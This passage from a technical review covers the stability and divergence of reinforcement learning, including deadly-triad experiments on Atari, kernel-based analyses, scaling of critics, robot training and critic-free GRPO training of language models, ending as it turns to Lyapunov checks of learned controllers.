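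Both designs vary the reference that the controller follows instead of adding noise to the plant's input. On the hypersonic aircraft, for example, the velocity command slowly rises and falls by about 50 feet per second. A good controller follows slow commands closely, so more of the excitation reaches the state. The plant must still move away from its operating point to produce the data, so this reduces the conflict with stability but does not remove it.

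Wallace (2024), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, adds two measures against poor conditioning. The first splits a plant into smaller control loops where its physics allow. For the aircraft in the 2025 paper, this gives two critics with 3 and 10 weights instead of one with 21. The second rescales the state variables. If a speed varies by 100 and an angle by 0.01, their squares differ by a factor of $10^8$, and changing units can remove that difference without changing the problem.

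### Comparison with deep fitted value iteration

The 2025 paper compares IPA with two deep methods by Michael Lutter and colleagues, continuous and robust fitted value iteration. Both train neural networks in simulation and need a model of the plant. The robust version adds adversarial disturbances during training. On the unstable two-state plant, all three methods had nearly the same average cost. The table shows the average costs (lower is better) on the other two plants.

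| Plant | Model error | IPA | Continuous fitted value iteration | Robust fitted value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | none | 12.12 | 8.99 | 16.26 |
| Pendulum | 25% in length | 5.77 | 7.01 | 23.15 |
| Hypersonic aircraft | none | 24.69 | 29.79 | 33.37 |
| Hypersonic aircraft | 25% in lift | 32.45 | 63.80 | 74.15 |

The aircraft flies at Mach 15, tends to pitch up, and at first responds to its elevator in the wrong direction. In every test, IPA brought speed to within 1 foot per second and flight-path angle to within 0.01 degrees of their targets after 25 seconds. Without model error, the continuous deep method met both limits in 3.9% of tests and the robust one in 1.25%. When the limits were ten times as wide and the methods had twice as long to meet them, all three succeeded in at least 99% of tests. IPA used 30 data samples from one simulated flight, while the deep methods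 used 173 million samples from more than five million flights. Wallace and Si spent about two weeks tuning the deep methods for this aircraft.

Part of IPA's advantage comes from the choice of test. The aircraft started within 100 feet per second of a cruising speed of 15,060 and within one degree of level flight, where a quadratic critic should be accurate. The pendulum could start hanging straight down, far from the upright target, and there the continuous deep method had a lower average cost than IPA when the model was correct. IPA's critic was also least accurate near the hanging position.

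IPA also had more information than the deep methods in the tests with model error, because it learned from the altered plant while they trained on the original model. This reflects a practical advantage of IPA, since an engineer could run one training flight but not five million. But the 2025 comparison does not include an ordinary LQR controller, so it doesn't show how much of IPA's performance came from learning or how well a classical design would have done with the same model. In the 2024 paper, which does include LQR baselines, Wallace and Si report that their learned policy came much closer to the optimum than an LQR design based on the inaccurate model.

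## Experiments on divergence in deep reinforcement learning

Wallace and Si could compare learned weights with a known solution. The true value function of an Atari game is unknown, but a limit on its values is easy to calculate. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100, so an estimate of 1,000 must be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, by van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), was the first systematic study to use this limit. It calls any estimate beyond ±100 soft divergence, to distinguish it from growth without limit.

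### Deep Q-networks on Atari

The study tested variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play many Atari games from screen images. DQN contains the whole deadly triad, because it trains a network by Q-learning on replayed data. Its target uses the best next action under the current estimates:

$$r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u').$$

Taking the maximum over estimated action values also adds bias. If every action is worth 10 and the estimates scatter around 10, the largest estimate is usually above 10. Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by choosing the action with one network and valuing it with another. The usual version chooses with the current network and values with the target network. To separate the two effects, van Hasselt and colleagues also tested the reverse, choosing with the target network and valuing with the current one.

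The experiments covered all 336 combinations of four kinds of target, three return lengths (1, 3 or 10 steps), four network sizes and seven forms of prioritised replay. Prioritised replay samples transitions with large TD errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy. Each setting was run three times on each of 57 games, for about 57,000 runs of 20 million frames each.

Plain Q-learning, which uses the current network to both select and evaluate actions, soft-diverged in 61% of runs, compared with 33% for reverse double Q-learning and about 10% for ordinary double Q-learning. Taking the maximum over the target network's values was also among the most stable options. Correcting overestimation therefore reduced soft divergence, but using a separate target network reduced it more.

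Longer returns and less prioritisation also reduced soft divergence, as the linear theory would suggest. With plain Q-learning, the rate fell from 94% for one-step returns to 21% for ten-step returns. The strongest prioritisation raised the rate from 52% to 77% with plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% with double Q-learning. The researchers expected larger networks to soft-diverge less because they would behave more like tables, but plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% with larger ones. Network size made little difference with double Q-learning.

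No run produced infinite or undefined values, though estimates often exceeded a million and then typically fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding one weight, $u$, to the two-state example, so that the critic estimates the values as $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. With equal sampling, $\gamma=0.99$ and a start at $w=1$ and $u=0$, small learning steps push $u$ towards 48. The features are then nearly equal, at about 49 and 50, and $w$ shrinks to zero. On the way, the estimate for state 2 climbs from 2 to about 2,300. A critic that can change its features can therefore recover from a divergence that would continue forever with fixed features.

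Settings with unrealistic values tended to score worse, but the relationship was loose. Some Q-learning settings with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because the values still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The largest networks produced the most unrealistic values under Q-learning but also some of the best scores. The best setting combined plain Q-learning targets, the least stable type overall, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

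*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) reports divergence in only 0.9% of its experiments, and fewer problems with high-capacity networks, which can fit each Bellman update almost perfectly. Unbounded divergence was rare in both studies. Their results on network size are harder to reconcile, because a larger network can fit its targets better while its own estimates raise those targets.

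### How an update spreads to other states

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, traced divergence to the way a network generalises. Let $Q$ be the vector of all the Q-values and $TQ$ the vector of their targets. For a small step size $\alpha$, one expected update gives

$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \alpha K D\,(TQ-Q), \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla_w Q_i \cdot \nabla_w Q_j.$$

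The diagonal matrix $D$ holds the share $\rho_i$ of the data from each state–action pair $i$. The matrix $K$, called the neural tangent kernel, describes how correcting the estimate for one pair changes the estimates for the others. For a table, $K$ is the identity matrix, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. In the original two-state example, correcting state 1 changes the estimate for state 2 by twice as much as the estimate for state 1.

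For a constant $K$ and a small enough step size, Achiam and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction if, for every pair $i$,

$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j\ne i}|K_{ij}|\rho_j \le (1-\gamma)K_{ii}\rho_i.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the combined influence of all other state-action pairs can be at most 0.5% of a pair's influence on itself. Achiam and colleagues call this condition extremely restrictive because it nearly requires a tabular representation. The condition suggests measuring how far corrections spread, though it cannot explain why deep Q-learning usually works. In untrained networks with data from three simulated robots, ReLU units commonly spread corrections furthest, while sine units kept them more local.

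Their remedy, PreQN, cancels the spread within each batch by solving $KZ=TQ-Q$ and using $Z$ in place of the TD errors. It then shortens the step until the Q-values move in nearly the intended direction. PreQN uses no target network, second critic or adaptive optimiser. On five MuJoCo tasks with seven runs each, it was competitive with TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), two standard off-policy methods that use two critics and target networks. It did better on Swimmer and Ant and worse on Hopper.

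These results used sine units. With ReLU units, PreQN occasionally diverged because it cancels the spread of updates only between state-action pairs in the same batch. A lower learning rate stopped the divergence but reduced performance. Improving the updates also did not guarantee better control. Sine units made TD3's values move more directly towards their targets, but TD3 generally earned less reward with them than with ReLU units, although nobody had retuned it for sine units.

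The kernel and the data both change during training. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) reports stable learning with a kernel-based method but notes that kernel theory normally relies on assumptions that conflict with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Predicting an explosion from an eigenvalue

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset, so the learner never gets to try an action that it overvalues and find out that it is bad. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, used the kernel to predict when values would explode in this setting. Let $X$ be the state–action pairs in the data and $X^*$ the next states paired with the policy's chosen actions. Their test is the largest eigenvalue of

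$$M = \gamma K(X^*,X) - K(X,X).$$

A positive eigenvalue means some pattern of TD errors grows. Raising an estimate then raises its target even more, so the gap between them keeps widening. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. In the original two-state example, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.94. This is the earlier stability number, $A=-0.47$, with its sign reversed and summed over two transitions instead of averaged.

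In tests with different discount factors, the eigenvalue was positive in exactly the runs whose values later passed a million. The theory also predicts that, for a two-layer network under plain gradient descent, the inverse of the error falls linearly to zero in a finite number of steps. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run, which predicted a collapse at step 605, and the network's values and weights became undefined at that step. Under Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, the theory predicts slower growth. The weights grow linearly, and the values grow as time raised to the power of the number of layers. The values of their three-layer critics did grow cubically.

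The predictions apply only after the kernel has settled into a fixed direction and the policy's actions have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues observed this in all their tasks but could not explain why it happens. They also left out averaged target networks and state that the analysis does not extend to online learning, where new data keep changing the kernel.

Self-excitation is strong in ordinary ReLU networks because they extrapolate almost linearly. In one untrained two-layer network, changing the output at $(0.1, 0.2)$ changed the output at $(4,4)$ by about 4.5 times as much. The policy then favours actions at the edge of the allowed range, where data are scarce. LayerNorm makes the influence of one point on another fade with distance. On a walking task, it kept the eigenvalue low and the values stable, while weight decay and dropout had little effect. BatchNorm worked at first, but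 its eigenvalue later rose and its values oscillated.

LayerNorm raised scores most where data were poor. Yue and colleagues added it to Diff-QL, an offline method that also penalises departures from the recorded actions. On six maze tasks, the average score over the last ten checkpoints rose from 29.6 to 80.8. Diff-QL's published best checkpoints averaged 75.4, so training could reach good policies without LayerNorm but often did not keep them. On nine locomotion tasks with only 1% of the data, LayerNorm raised the total score of another method, CQL, from about 50 to 300. With all the data, it changed little. These gains do not prove that either method converges.

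### Many updates per sample

Data from a real robot are expensive, so researchers often make many gradient updates for each new sample. Returns eventually collapse if the ratio of updates to samples is too high. One explanation was primacy bias, the idea that a network overfits its first experiences and can no longer learn from later ones. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* by collecting 1,000 random samples on a finger-spinning task and then training SAC on them for 25,000 to 100,000 updates before collecting more.

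The values exploded even on the training samples, where ordinary overfitting would have left them accurate. Longer pre-training produced larger values and lower returns, but many agents recovered once enough new data had corrected the values. Restricting the actor to actions similar to those in the data reduced the explosion without eliminating it. Hussing and colleagues conclude that overestimates of unseen actions start the divergence and that Adam's momentum probably amplifies it. Values also diverged at arbitrary times in normal training with 32 updates per sample, so early data cannot be the whole explanation.

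Weight decay and dropout helped only partly. Dividing the critic's last hidden-layer output by its length worked better. The features then always have length 1, so only the output weights can set the scale of the values. On 15 tasks with ten runs each, an agent with this critic did about as well with 8 updates per sample as the standard method did with 32 and periodic resets of the whole network. It also learned to control a simulated dog, a task where SAC with resets did no better than random actions.

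Performance still dropped slightly between 8 and 32 updates. Resetting the actor recovered much of the loss, which suggests that part of the problem lay outside the critic. On a hopping task, the cause seemed to be underestimation. SAC takes the lower of two critics' estimates to counter overestimation. Replacing the pair with a single normalised critic gave better results than full resets on that task, but a single critic was unstable in some other tasks.

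Researchers often describe these failures as loss of plasticity, meaning that a network gradually loses the ability to fit new targets. Common signs are dormant units, which output almost nothing, and a fall in the effective number of independent features. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, distinguished these signs from growing value estimates in 612 runs on five MuJoCo tasks. The critics were wide networks with 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation. An automatic check stopped any run whose critic loss passed $10^8$ or whose average value estimate passed $10^6$.

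On HalfCheetah with 16 updates per sample, more than three quarters of the critic's units went dormant, yet returns kept rising for 60,000 steps and the guard stopped no runs. On Walker2d with 4 updates per sample, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seed. The growth of the values in the first 10,000 learning steps helped predict which runs the guard would stop. When a stopped run was compared with one that was not stopped, the stopped run had shown more early growth 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, where chance would give 50%. The share of dormant units predicted stops no better than chance, and for TD3 neither did early growth.

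LayerNorm again prevented divergence. The guard stopped none of the 32 Walker2d runs with LayerNorm and 17 of the 32 without it. But among the 15 pairs in which neither run was stopped, the median return was 85 with LayerNorm and 252 without it. This comparison favours the plain critic, because it excludes the seeds on which that critic failed, and it covers only one task for 80,000 steps. It is still some evidence that stabilising a critic can lower returns.

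### Learning without replay or target networks

Deep reinforcement learning can become unstable without replay, even though replay makes the data off-policy, which is one element of the deadly triad. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) cut the buffers of DQN, PPO and SAC to a single transition, and all three failed to learn stably, even after tuning. Consecutive transitions are very similar, so without replay a network can go through a long run of nearly identical updates.

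Redesigned methods can learn without a replay buffer. According to *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the StreamX agents from the 2024 work learn reliably with one shared set of settings and no replay, batches or target networks. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) attributes much of the progress to normalisation, but finds that tasks such as four-legged walking are still inefficient to learn from scratch this way. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) found in *Squeezing More from the Stream* that adding a second objective, predicting future features, destabilised training. They had to change the direction of the updates before the addition improved scores.

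Target networks seem easier to replace. In an online test by Yue and colleagues, SAC without an averaged target network scored near zero on two tasks, but adding LayerNorm restored its usual performance. PreQN and PQN also work without target networks.

### Four separate failures

Papers use "instability" for at least four problems, each of which can occur without the others: weights that grow without limit, value estimates that stay bounded but are wrong, policies that keep changing, and controllers that do not stabilise the system.

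A critic's weights can grow without bound while its values stay bounded. If the critic divides its features by their length, multiplying all the weights and biases of the last hidden layer by 1,000 leaves every value unchanged, so monitoring only the values would not reveal the growth. A policy can also be good when the Q-values are enormous, because multiplying them all by 1,000 does not change which action is best.

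Value estimates can also be wrong without exceeding the limit used in the Atari study. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a reward raises the value of an action both in the current state and in the similar state that follows, so the target selects the same action again. Repeatedly replaying one transition with reward $r$ can push its value up to $r/(1-\gamma)$. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate can reach 100 even if the true value is 1, and this would not count as soft divergence. In the game *Alien*, the paper finds that the action in a transition often matches the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. This is consistent with the loop, but repeating an action is often the right choice in a game. Values can also be too low,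 as on the hopping task, and *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) finds that shrinking the actor leads the critic to underestimate.

Policies can keep changing while the weights stay bounded. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a few DQN updates change which action has the highest estimated value in a large fraction of states. This churn differs from Bertsekas's cycle between two policies. It probably comes from noisy updates to a deep network, and it may also help exploration. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) reported behavior closer to Bertsekas's cycle in small DQN agents. On a problem designed as a worst case, 7 of 30 runs settled where two actions had similar values, and their policies oscillated. Most of the other runs settled on the inferior policy,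 a failure that a test for divergence would not have detected.

A controller can fail to stabilise even when none of the other three problems is present, as happened with exact policy iteration under heavy discounting. But a changing policy can be safe. If the controller of the one-number pole switches at random between gains of 1.5 and 2.5, the tilt still halves in size at every step.

### Clipped rewards, resets and tested settings

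The Atari experiments could hardly have revealed an unstable plant, because Van Hasselt and colleagues clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, as DQN usually does. If a designer clipped the cost of the one-number pole at 1 in the same way, the total discounted cost of never pushing would be at most 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, even though the tilt doubles at every step. Clipping also assigns the same cost to small and large failures. It helps keep the critic's targets in range, but an engineer who needs the controller to limit large deviations cannot discard the difference in size.

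Resetting the environment after each episode hides slow instability. Hussing and colleagues measured returns over episodes of 1,000 steps. In that time, a deviation of 0.01 that grows by 0.1% per step reaches only 0.027, which would barely affect the score. After 10,000 steps, it would be about 219.

Results can also change abruptly outside the tested settings. With 16 updates per sample on Walker2d, Bu and colleagues' guard stopped none of the 24 runs with critics 256 units wide but all 10 runs with critics 2,048 units wide. The runs with wider critics also used larger batches. Longer training could produce more failures, because values were still rising at 80,000 steps in 30 of the 33 Walker2d runs that the guard had not stopped. Even if the settings stay the same, a failure rate of about 10% is statistically compatible with seeing no divergence in 32 runs with LayerNorm.

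## What large training runs show

Small-scale experiments on divergence have found conflicting effects of network size. Experiments since 2024 suggest that size makes an unregularised critic less stable, but that a regularised critic often learns better as it grows. The largest runs, which train language models, mostly avoid bootstrapping.

### Larger critics

Value-based controllers long used networks with well under a million weights. *Stop Regressing* (2024) cites several earlier studies in which adding weights alone made value-based agents worse. For *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues trained more than 15,000 agents to find out what makes a large critic work. Their method, BRO, is a version of SAC with a critic of about five million weights, roughly seven times the usual size. It applies LayerNorm after every dense layer, penalises large weights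 and periodically resets the whole network. BRO reached more than 80% of the maximum score on 33 of 40 hard simulated tasks, compared with 18 for the best earlier method without a learned dynamics model.

BRO was run with three different networks on simulated dog tasks to isolate the effect of the architecture. Spectral normalisation, in the second row, limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

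| Network | Final return | Mean Q-value | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's own | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

The plain network's average value estimate was more than a thousand times the highest possible discounted return, which is 100 in these tasks at $\gamma=0.99$. The spectral network's estimates were far more realistic, but its return was even lower, so curbing overestimation was not enough for good control.

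Nauman and colleagues varied the critic from 0.55 to 26 million weights, and the gains levelled off at about five million. A 26-million-weight critic with one update per sample did better than a small one with 15, in a third of the time. The same network performed poorly in standard SAC, so the architecture alone was not sufficient.

Remedies also don't transfer reliably between algorithms. *Stop Regressing* trains the critic to classify returns into ranges instead of predicting a single number, which scaled better than ordinary regression in its experiments. But when Nauman and colleagues added classification losses to their method without further changes, many runs became unstable and did not finish.

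Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, investigated why size helps a regularised critic. They trained critics 256 to 4,096 units wide and measured TD error on held-out transitions. With narrow critics, larger batches lowered the error on the training data but often raised it on the held-out data. Wide critics could use much larger batches before this happened.

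The researchers' explanation is that a narrow network cannot correct some value estimates without disturbing others, which makes the targets for those others worse. A large batch adds to the problem because it averages out the noise and moves the network more directly towards bad targets. To test this, they trained a second critic on the first one's targets without letting the second critic affect those targets. The quality of the targets mattered more than the second critic's capacity to fit them. Even a wide second critic had a high held-out error when the first was narrow, while narrower second critics fit a wide first critic's targets fairly well.

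### Predicting large runs from small ones

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, asked whether cheap runs can forecast expensive ones. They measured how much data $D$ an agent needs to reach a given return when it makes $\sigma$ updates per sample. The results followed

$$D(\sigma) = D_{\min}\Big[1+\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}\Big)^{-\alpha}\Big],$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the amount needed however many updates the agent makes. On the DeepMind Control tasks, the fit gave $\sigma_0=0.45$ and $\alpha=0.74$. The best batch size fell as $\sigma^{-0.47}$ and the best learning rate as $\sigma^{-0.26}$. Going from one update per sample to eight therefore saves 28% of the data and takes 2.2 times as much computation. On four OpenAI Gym tasks, with $\sigma_0=4.02$ and $\alpha=0.69$, the same change saves 55% of the data for 1.8 times the computation. The networks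 were small, with between 0.15 and 4.9 million weights.

Fu and colleagues added the number of weights $N$ to the relation:

$$D(\sigma,N) = D_{\min} + \Big(\frac{a}{\sigma}\Big)^{\alpha} + \Big(\frac{b}{N}\Big)^{\beta}.$$

Averaged over four tasks, its predictions were off by 10% on the settings used for the fit and by 18% on settings outside that range. Putting all the extra computation into updates required 26% more data than the best split between updates and size, while putting it all into size required 11% more.

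These relations describe how much data is needed to reach a given return, but not what happens to the policy afterwards. Rybkin and colleagues averaged returns over random seeds and then fitted a curve that never falls. They acknowledge that returns can drop after reaching the target, and that the fitted curve then differs greatly from the real one. This procedure is reasonable for estimating data needs, but it removes the drops that a test of improvement at every step would have to count.

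Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extended such forecasts to much larger runs of A2C, an actor-critic method that learns from nearly fresh data. In two games, Starpilot and Craftax, the best model size grew roughly as $C^{0.44}$ and $C^{0.43}$, where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Average return was hard to extrapolate, so they compared agents on the same game levels and computed Elo ratings, as in chess. The fitted rating rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax with each tenfold increase in computation. In runs of $10^{19}$ operations, the actual ratings were about 80 points below the forecast in both games. The Craftax agent still scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, but it used 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

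In Craftax, the ranking of two model sizes reversed twice, against the overall trend. The larger model did better at $10^{14}$ operations, the smaller at $3\times10^{14}$ and the larger again at $10^{15}$. Around the middle budget, agents learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting enemies, although fighting still earned rewards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model could reuse its capacity for the new skill and benefited from seeing more data for the same computation. They doubt that a single scaling law holds in every environment. Average performance can also rise while one skill declines, as fighting did here.

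### Errors that build up over long horizons

More data does not always help a value-based method. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) trained offline methods on datasets of one million to one billion transitions. The four simulated tasks were moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two button puzzles and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. To rule out other causes, the researchers gave the learner exact states instead of images and made sure the data covered the necessary behaviour.

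None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the cubes. Success rates often stopped improving well below 100%. Enlarging one method's networks 35-fold, to 591 million weights, helped on some tasks but did not solve them, and it sometimes made results worse. Each of those runs took eight days.

Park and colleagues used a simpler problem to look for the cause. A combination lock has $H$ states in a row and two actions. One moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, with no discounting. They compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a version that uses 64-step returns, for $H$ between 256 and 4,096. Both had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its Q-values, and these grew with distance from the end.

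At $H=4{,}096$, the value of the first state depends on a chain of 4,096 one-step targets or 64 longer ones. If every target adds a bias of 0.01 in the same direction, the final error is about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with the longer ones. The value can therefore be badly wrong even when the TD error is low. The horizon has the same effect as the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted error bounds. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

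Longer returns also improved results on many of the robot tasks, but bootstrapping was not the only problem. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and learns no values, also failed on the cube task. Progress on that task required splitting the policy into one part that picks intermediate goals and another that pursues them. SHARSA, which combines this split with longer returns, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks. It did not master them all, and its results did not always improve with more data.

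An $n$-step return includes the recorded actions even when they were bad. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several sampled alternatives. Otherwise it uses a one-step target. This did better than fixed return lengths on the combination lock, though it still depends on the critic's ratings.

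*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) uses inequalities that hold in a noise-free system, where the best possible value is at least the return from the recorded actions followed by optimal play. A poor recording therefore gives only a weak lower bound, and random dynamics bias the method. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can discard information that no algorithm can recover, so doing so cannot be safe in every problem.

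### Robots trained in parallel simulation

Many robot controllers are trained without old data. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a successful recipe that combines PPO, massively parallel simulators and random variation of the simulated physics. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues used thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot to train a walking policy for flat ground in under four minutes. PPO still bootstraps, but its critic learns from fresh data, which keeps the mismatch between the data and the current policy small but does not restore the improvement bound behind PPO.

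*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) returns to replayed data for robots with many joints, where fresh data cover too little of the state space. It runs 1,024 simulations in parallel and makes only two updates, each with a batch of 2,048 transitions, for every 1,024 new transitions, so each transition enters about four updates on average. In BRO's default setting, with ten updates of 128 transitions for each new one, the average is 1,280. With fewer updates, errors have fewer chances to feed back into the targets.

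FlashSAC's actor and critic have 2.5 million weights each. After every gradient step, the algorithm rescales each weight vector to length 1, so the weights stay bounded. It also normalises the features and keeps the rewards within a fixed scale. BatchNorm worked well in FlashSAC, although it lowered PQN's Atari scores.

Kim and colleagues compared FlashSAC with PPO on a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes of simulated training to walk stably on flat ground, while PPO needed three hours. Climbing 15-centimetre stairs took about four hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO. On simpler robots in simulation, FlashSAC was only slightly better. These demonstrations cover particular surfaces and do not establish a region of states from which the robot always recovers.

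The right precautions also depend on the amount of data. *WarpSAC* (2026) argues that some stabilisers designed for scarce data, such as taking the lower of two critics' estimates, may not help when simulation supplies abundant data. Changes in the plant can also destabilise learning. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, the performance of standard SAC on a simulated race car got progressively worse after a mild change in the dynamics, while a modified version remained stable.

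### Language models without a critic

In reinforcement learning for language models, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance from checking the answer to a mathematics problem. In 2024 Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$:

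$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one $-0.58$. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no learning signal.

Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. GRPO increases the average over all answers and tokens of

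$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. This is PPO's objective with the group comparison in place of a critic. Because the target contains only observed rewards, a wrong value estimate cannot feed on itself, as it does in Baird's counterexample. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, used this method to train a network with 671 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as Park and colleagues' largest.

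GRPO relies on restarting from exactly the same state as often as needed, which a developer can do with text but not with a real plant. It also gives every token in a long answer the same credit, which makes the learning signal noisy.

Some developers keep a critic for this reason but still avoid bootstrapping. *T1* (2026) trains a language model to work in a computer terminal, using PPO with a critic as large as the model. It sets both $\gamma$ and PPO's averaging parameter $\lambda$ to 1, so the critic's target is the total reward the model actually received. Training the critic is then an ordinary regression problem, though not necessarily an easy one. In runs with a 27-billion-weight model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the actor's changed the explained variance from $-39$ to $0.11$. At $-39$, the variance of the critic's errors is 40 times that of the returns,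 far worse than predicting a constant.

### Stale data and collapsed runs

Generating long answers is slow, so developers make several updates with each batch. DeepSeek's account of R1 describes generating 8,192 answers at a time and dividing them among 16 updates. By the last update, the model has changed 15 times since it wrote the answers. Many systems also generate new answers while training continues, so the model changes even more before it trains on them.

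An exact correction for the older policy would weight each answer by the product of its token ratios. If every ratio in a 10,000-token answer is 1.001, the product is about 22,000, so a few answers can dominate an update. GRPO uses the individual ratios instead, which reduces the variance but leaves the correction incomplete. Clipping limits the ratio in only one direction for each sign of the advantage. With a negative advantage, the minimum in the objective leaves large ratios unclipped, so a token that has become ten times as likely since it was generated gets ten times the normal weight.

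Technical reports from 2025 describe several kinds of collapse:

- Qiying Yu and colleagues found that a model's answers became too similar to provide useful comparisons. Their method, DAPO, raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and discarded groups in which all answers were right or all were wrong. With other changes, this raised the score of a 32-billion-weight model on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50.
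- Chujie Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba reported collapses that were often irreversible, and blamed noise from the token ratios. Their method, GSPO, clips the geometric mean of the ratios over a whole answer. In the example above, that mean is 1.001.
- The company MiniMax found that its software for generating text and its software for training assigned different probabilities to the same tokens. Rewards failed to rise until it computed the final layer with higher numerical precision.

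The MiniMax case shows that data can be off-policy even when both programs use identical weights. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few subnetworks, called experts. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts that one such model used for the same answer. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported two remedies for its V3.2 model. It reused the recorded choice of experts during training, and it ignored answers with a negative advantage that had become too unlikely under the current model.

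Dropping bootstrapping removes one cause of instability, but the policy can still collapse through noisy weights, mismatched software or loss of variety.

### Empirical stability and theorems

Smooth curves summarise the settings that researchers tested. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits two formulas for how a language model's score grows with computation, and both match the fitted data almost perfectly. Forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit, but those for coding and planning varied more. Published results are also selective, because a company that loses weeks of computation to a failed run has little reason to describe it unless it has found a fix.

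In these reports, "stable" usually means that rewards keep rising and numerical values stay finite. A language model that answers mathematics questions has no equilibrium to return to, so its training curve provides no evidence about closed-loop stability. Robot results are closer to the control problem, but a robot with a high average return can still fall when starting from some states.

Researchers can reasonably defend relying on empirical stability. Cai and colleagues' theorem for wide networks can require more than $10^{14}$ samples, while Fu and colleagues' fitted relation predicts how much data is actually needed to within about 18%. In a simulator, unstable policies do no physical harm during training. A developer can discard a collapsed run, return to a saved copy and test the chosen controller before deployment.

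Large-scale testing can also put a statistical limit on the failure rate. If 4,096 simulated robots each walk for an hour without falling, a developer can be 95% confident that the average rate is below one fall per 1,370 hours under the simulated conditions. This limit depends on the terrain, physics and disturbances in the simulator, and it doesn't cover a slow drift that takes more than an hour to bring the robot down.

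## Checking or enforcing stability of a learned controller

Testing thousands of simulated robots can put an upper bound on the average failure rate, but it cannot show that a controller recovers from every state in a region. Proving this for one finished controller is easier than proving it for a training method, because the policy no longer changes. An engineer can also constrain learning so that it cannot produce a destabilising policy. Most methods of either kind need a model of the plant.

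### The decrease condition for a fixed controller

Fix a network policy $\pi$ and write $f_\pi(x)$ for the dynamics of the plant under it. A Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, must satisfy at every other state in the region

$$V(f_\pi(x)) - V(x) < 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \nabla V(x)^\top f_\pi(x) < 0,$$

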